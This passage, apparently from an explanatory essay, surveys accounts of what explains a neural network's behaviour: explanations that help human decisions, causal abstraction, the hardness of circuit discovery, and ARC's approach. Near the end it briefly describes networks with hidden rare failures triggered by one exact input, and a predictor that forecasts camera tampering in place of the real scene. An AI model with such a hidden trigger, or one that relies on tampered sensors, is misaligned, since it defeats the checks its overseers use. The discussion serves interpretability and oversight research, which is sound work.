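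This result comes close to proving that an agent without limits doesn't need explanations. But it assumes the agent already knows how the features are related to the disease, and scientists often want explanations because they don't know that. The result also doesn't apply if the explanation uses something the agent hasn't seen, such as the model's weights, because even a perfect reasoner could learn from that.

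Guo and colleagues then describe three imperfect agents and how explanations can help them:

- A *misinformed* agent works from a blurred version of the features, like a doctor who has only glanced at an X-ray. An explanation helps if it takes less effort to use than the features themselves.
- A *misoptimizing* agent has the right beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help the agent judge whether the model is likely to be right in this case, and so whether to follow it.
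- An *uninformed* agent doesn't know how the features or the predictions are related to the truth, and so can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. An explanation helps only if it includes information about the answer itself, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

On this analysis, the people who know least may need a reliable figure for the model's accuracy more than they need an explanation of its output, though one might have expected explanations to benefit them most.

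To measure actual gains, Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies of people working with AI and ran a simulation of their own.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Words that mattered to the model, highlighted | +10 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Random words, highlighted | +7 |
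| Judging whether book reviews are positive | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Judging whether beer reviews are positive | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |
| Telling whether a model was trained on toxic comments (simulated users) | One to five features found inside the model | 0 to +4 |

On hotel reviews, highlighting random words helped people almost as much as highlighting the right ones, and the margins of error overlap. The random highlights gave people no information about the model's reasons, so much of the benefit may have come from something else, such as reading more carefully.

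The difference between the tasks fits the message view well. People were poor at spotting fake reviews without help, so they had a lot to gain. They could already tell whether a review was positive, and most of the explanations contained little they hadn't taken into account. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have discovered this by first testing people without explanations.

In the last task, another language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions in place of people, so the result is weak evidence about how people would do. An ideal user would have got almost all the possible benefit from the first three features. The simulated user gained only 2 points with three features and 4 with five, still well short of what was possible.

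### True accounts that explain little

On the worldly view, what happens inside a network explains its behaviour whether or not anyone benefits from knowing it. But a full list of causes would contain billions of multiplications, and researchers would usually prefer to know what algorithm the network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an account of what it takes for a network to use a particular algorithm.

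Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. A natural algorithm is to judge each pair in turn and then compare the two judgements.

A network implements this algorithm, roughly, if researchers can match parts of the network to steps in the algorithm so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the step. Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is yes. If someone overwrites the second judgement with "different", the algorithm's answer becomes no. Making the corresponding change inside the network should therefore make it answer no as well. In symbols,

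$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the network, ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues used this method to find the three-step algorithm in a trained network. They couldn't find it by looking at separate groups of neurons, but succeeded when they let the translation mix the neurons' values in fixed proportions.

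The complexity of the translations we allow matters a great deal. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that if any translation is allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The required translations are so contrived that the researchers had trouble finding them despite knowing they existed.

One of Geiger and colleagues' examples shows how this can happen. A circuit judges the first pair and separately works out the final answer from all four pictures, without ever judging the second pair. But a researcher can always work out the missing judgement by comparing the first judgement with the answer. If the first pair matches and the answer is yes, for example, the second pair must match too. The researcher can define the "second judgement" this way and find changes to the circuit that affect it just as the algorithm requires.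 By the causal test, the circuit then implements the three-step algorithm.

Knowing this doesn't help much in predicting what the circuit will do with new pictures. If a child uses the three-step algorithm to compare shapes and faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also be able to handle a pair of arrows, because she only has to judge whether they match. The circuit has no separate judgement of the second pair to reuse. Geiger and colleagues argue that people usually want to understand more than the behaviour they have already observed, including what a system will do with new inputs, after more training, or on a task whose limits nobody has defined precisely. A true claim about the system's algorithm may not help with any of these.

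There is some evidence that claims based on simpler translations do help. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that located the relevant parts of language models using only translations that mix values in fixed proportions. This helped the researchers predict whether the models would get unfamiliar versions of a task right, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two values.

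A supporter of the worldly view can reply that only some translations pick out parts that the network uses, and that this is a fact about the network. That seems right, but the main reason to prefer those translations is that they help people predict new cases. Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them. So here, where researchers know every cause exactly, causes alone haven't been enough to pick out the explanation they want.

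### How hard it is to find the working parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, given the usual unproved assumptions. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about eight million years. Many versions remain intractable even if the network or the circuit is small in certain respects, or if an approximate answer will do.

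Some versions of the problem are easier. Suppose the whole network gives some output, and the output changes if we remove all the neurons. If we remove them one by one in a fixed order, at some point removing one more must change the output. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The circuit left just before that point still works and contains at least one neuron it needs, though it may also contain hundreds it doesn't.

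Like Rich and colleagues' theorem, these results concern methods that must work for every network, and trained networks may be easier to explain than the worst case. The results also assume that the researcher starts with the finished network. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, which could be much less work. Cole took years to find the factors of $2^{67}-1$, but someone who had picked the two factors and multiplied them would have known them from the start. These theorems therefore leave open whether real networks are easy to explain.

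In a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram makes a more sweeping argument. He thinks training assembles pieces of irreducible computation that happen to do the job, like building a wall from stones of whatever shapes are lying around. If so, there will usually be no explanation in human terms of why a network works.

But an explanation can help even if part of the network's behavior can't be explained. ARC imagines a network with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter. Those ten affect the output in no particular pattern, and by chance the network outputs 1 for about 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains why the figure is 49 percent and not 50. But someone who knows that only ten bits matter can get the exact figure by running the network 1,024 times, whereas sampling takes about 10,000 runs to tell 49 percent from 50. Wolfram's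 view is also compatible with averages being easy to predict, as they are in a gas.

The argument is stronger for rare failures. A network could contain something like the lock with 100 switches, and fail only on one exact combination of inputs that nothing else about the network reveals. Sampling would almost certainly miss that combination. So would any explanation a limited agent could find, unless whoever trained the network had kept a record of how the lock got there.

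### Where the accounts disagree

Gross and colleagues' smallest networks, which pick the largest number in a list, have so few possible inputs that a computer running a thousand a second could test them all in under five hours. Once someone has stored the results, they can answer any question about a network's outputs by looking it up. On the saved-work view, nobody then needs an explanation unless they expect to deal with longer lists or other networks. On the worldly view, the table of results doesn't show how the network picks the largest number, so that is still unexplained.

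The loan applicant in Dowek's example, by contrast, has only one question, so an explanation won't save her much work later, but on the message view she clearly needs one. The bank could partly answer her by running its model, much as the oracle's owner could test replacement parts for the exploding spaceship. If her application has 20 yes-or-no items, 20 runs will show whether changing any single item would have got her the loan. She needs the bank to tell her mainly because she can't run the model herself.

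The positions split differently over ARC's explanations. Suppose ARC succeeds, and a program reads a file as large as a trained network and correctly reports that the network fails once in 10¹⁸ runs. On the saved-work view, the file is an excellent explanation. On the compression view, it may not be an explanation, because it is no shorter than the network. On the message view, it explains something to the program but nothing to an engineer who wants to fix the failure, so the engineer still needs an explanation.

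The hardest case is the model that predicts what a camera will show. Two such models might make the same predictions for every input they will ever get, yet one predicts a face because it predicts that a person will be there, and the other because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. Since nobody can be sure which inputs are still to come, supporters of all four positions have a reason to find out which model they have. If the owner could guarantee that the inputs would never change, then on the saved-work view the owner could stop investigating, but on the worldly view the two predictions would still have different explanations.
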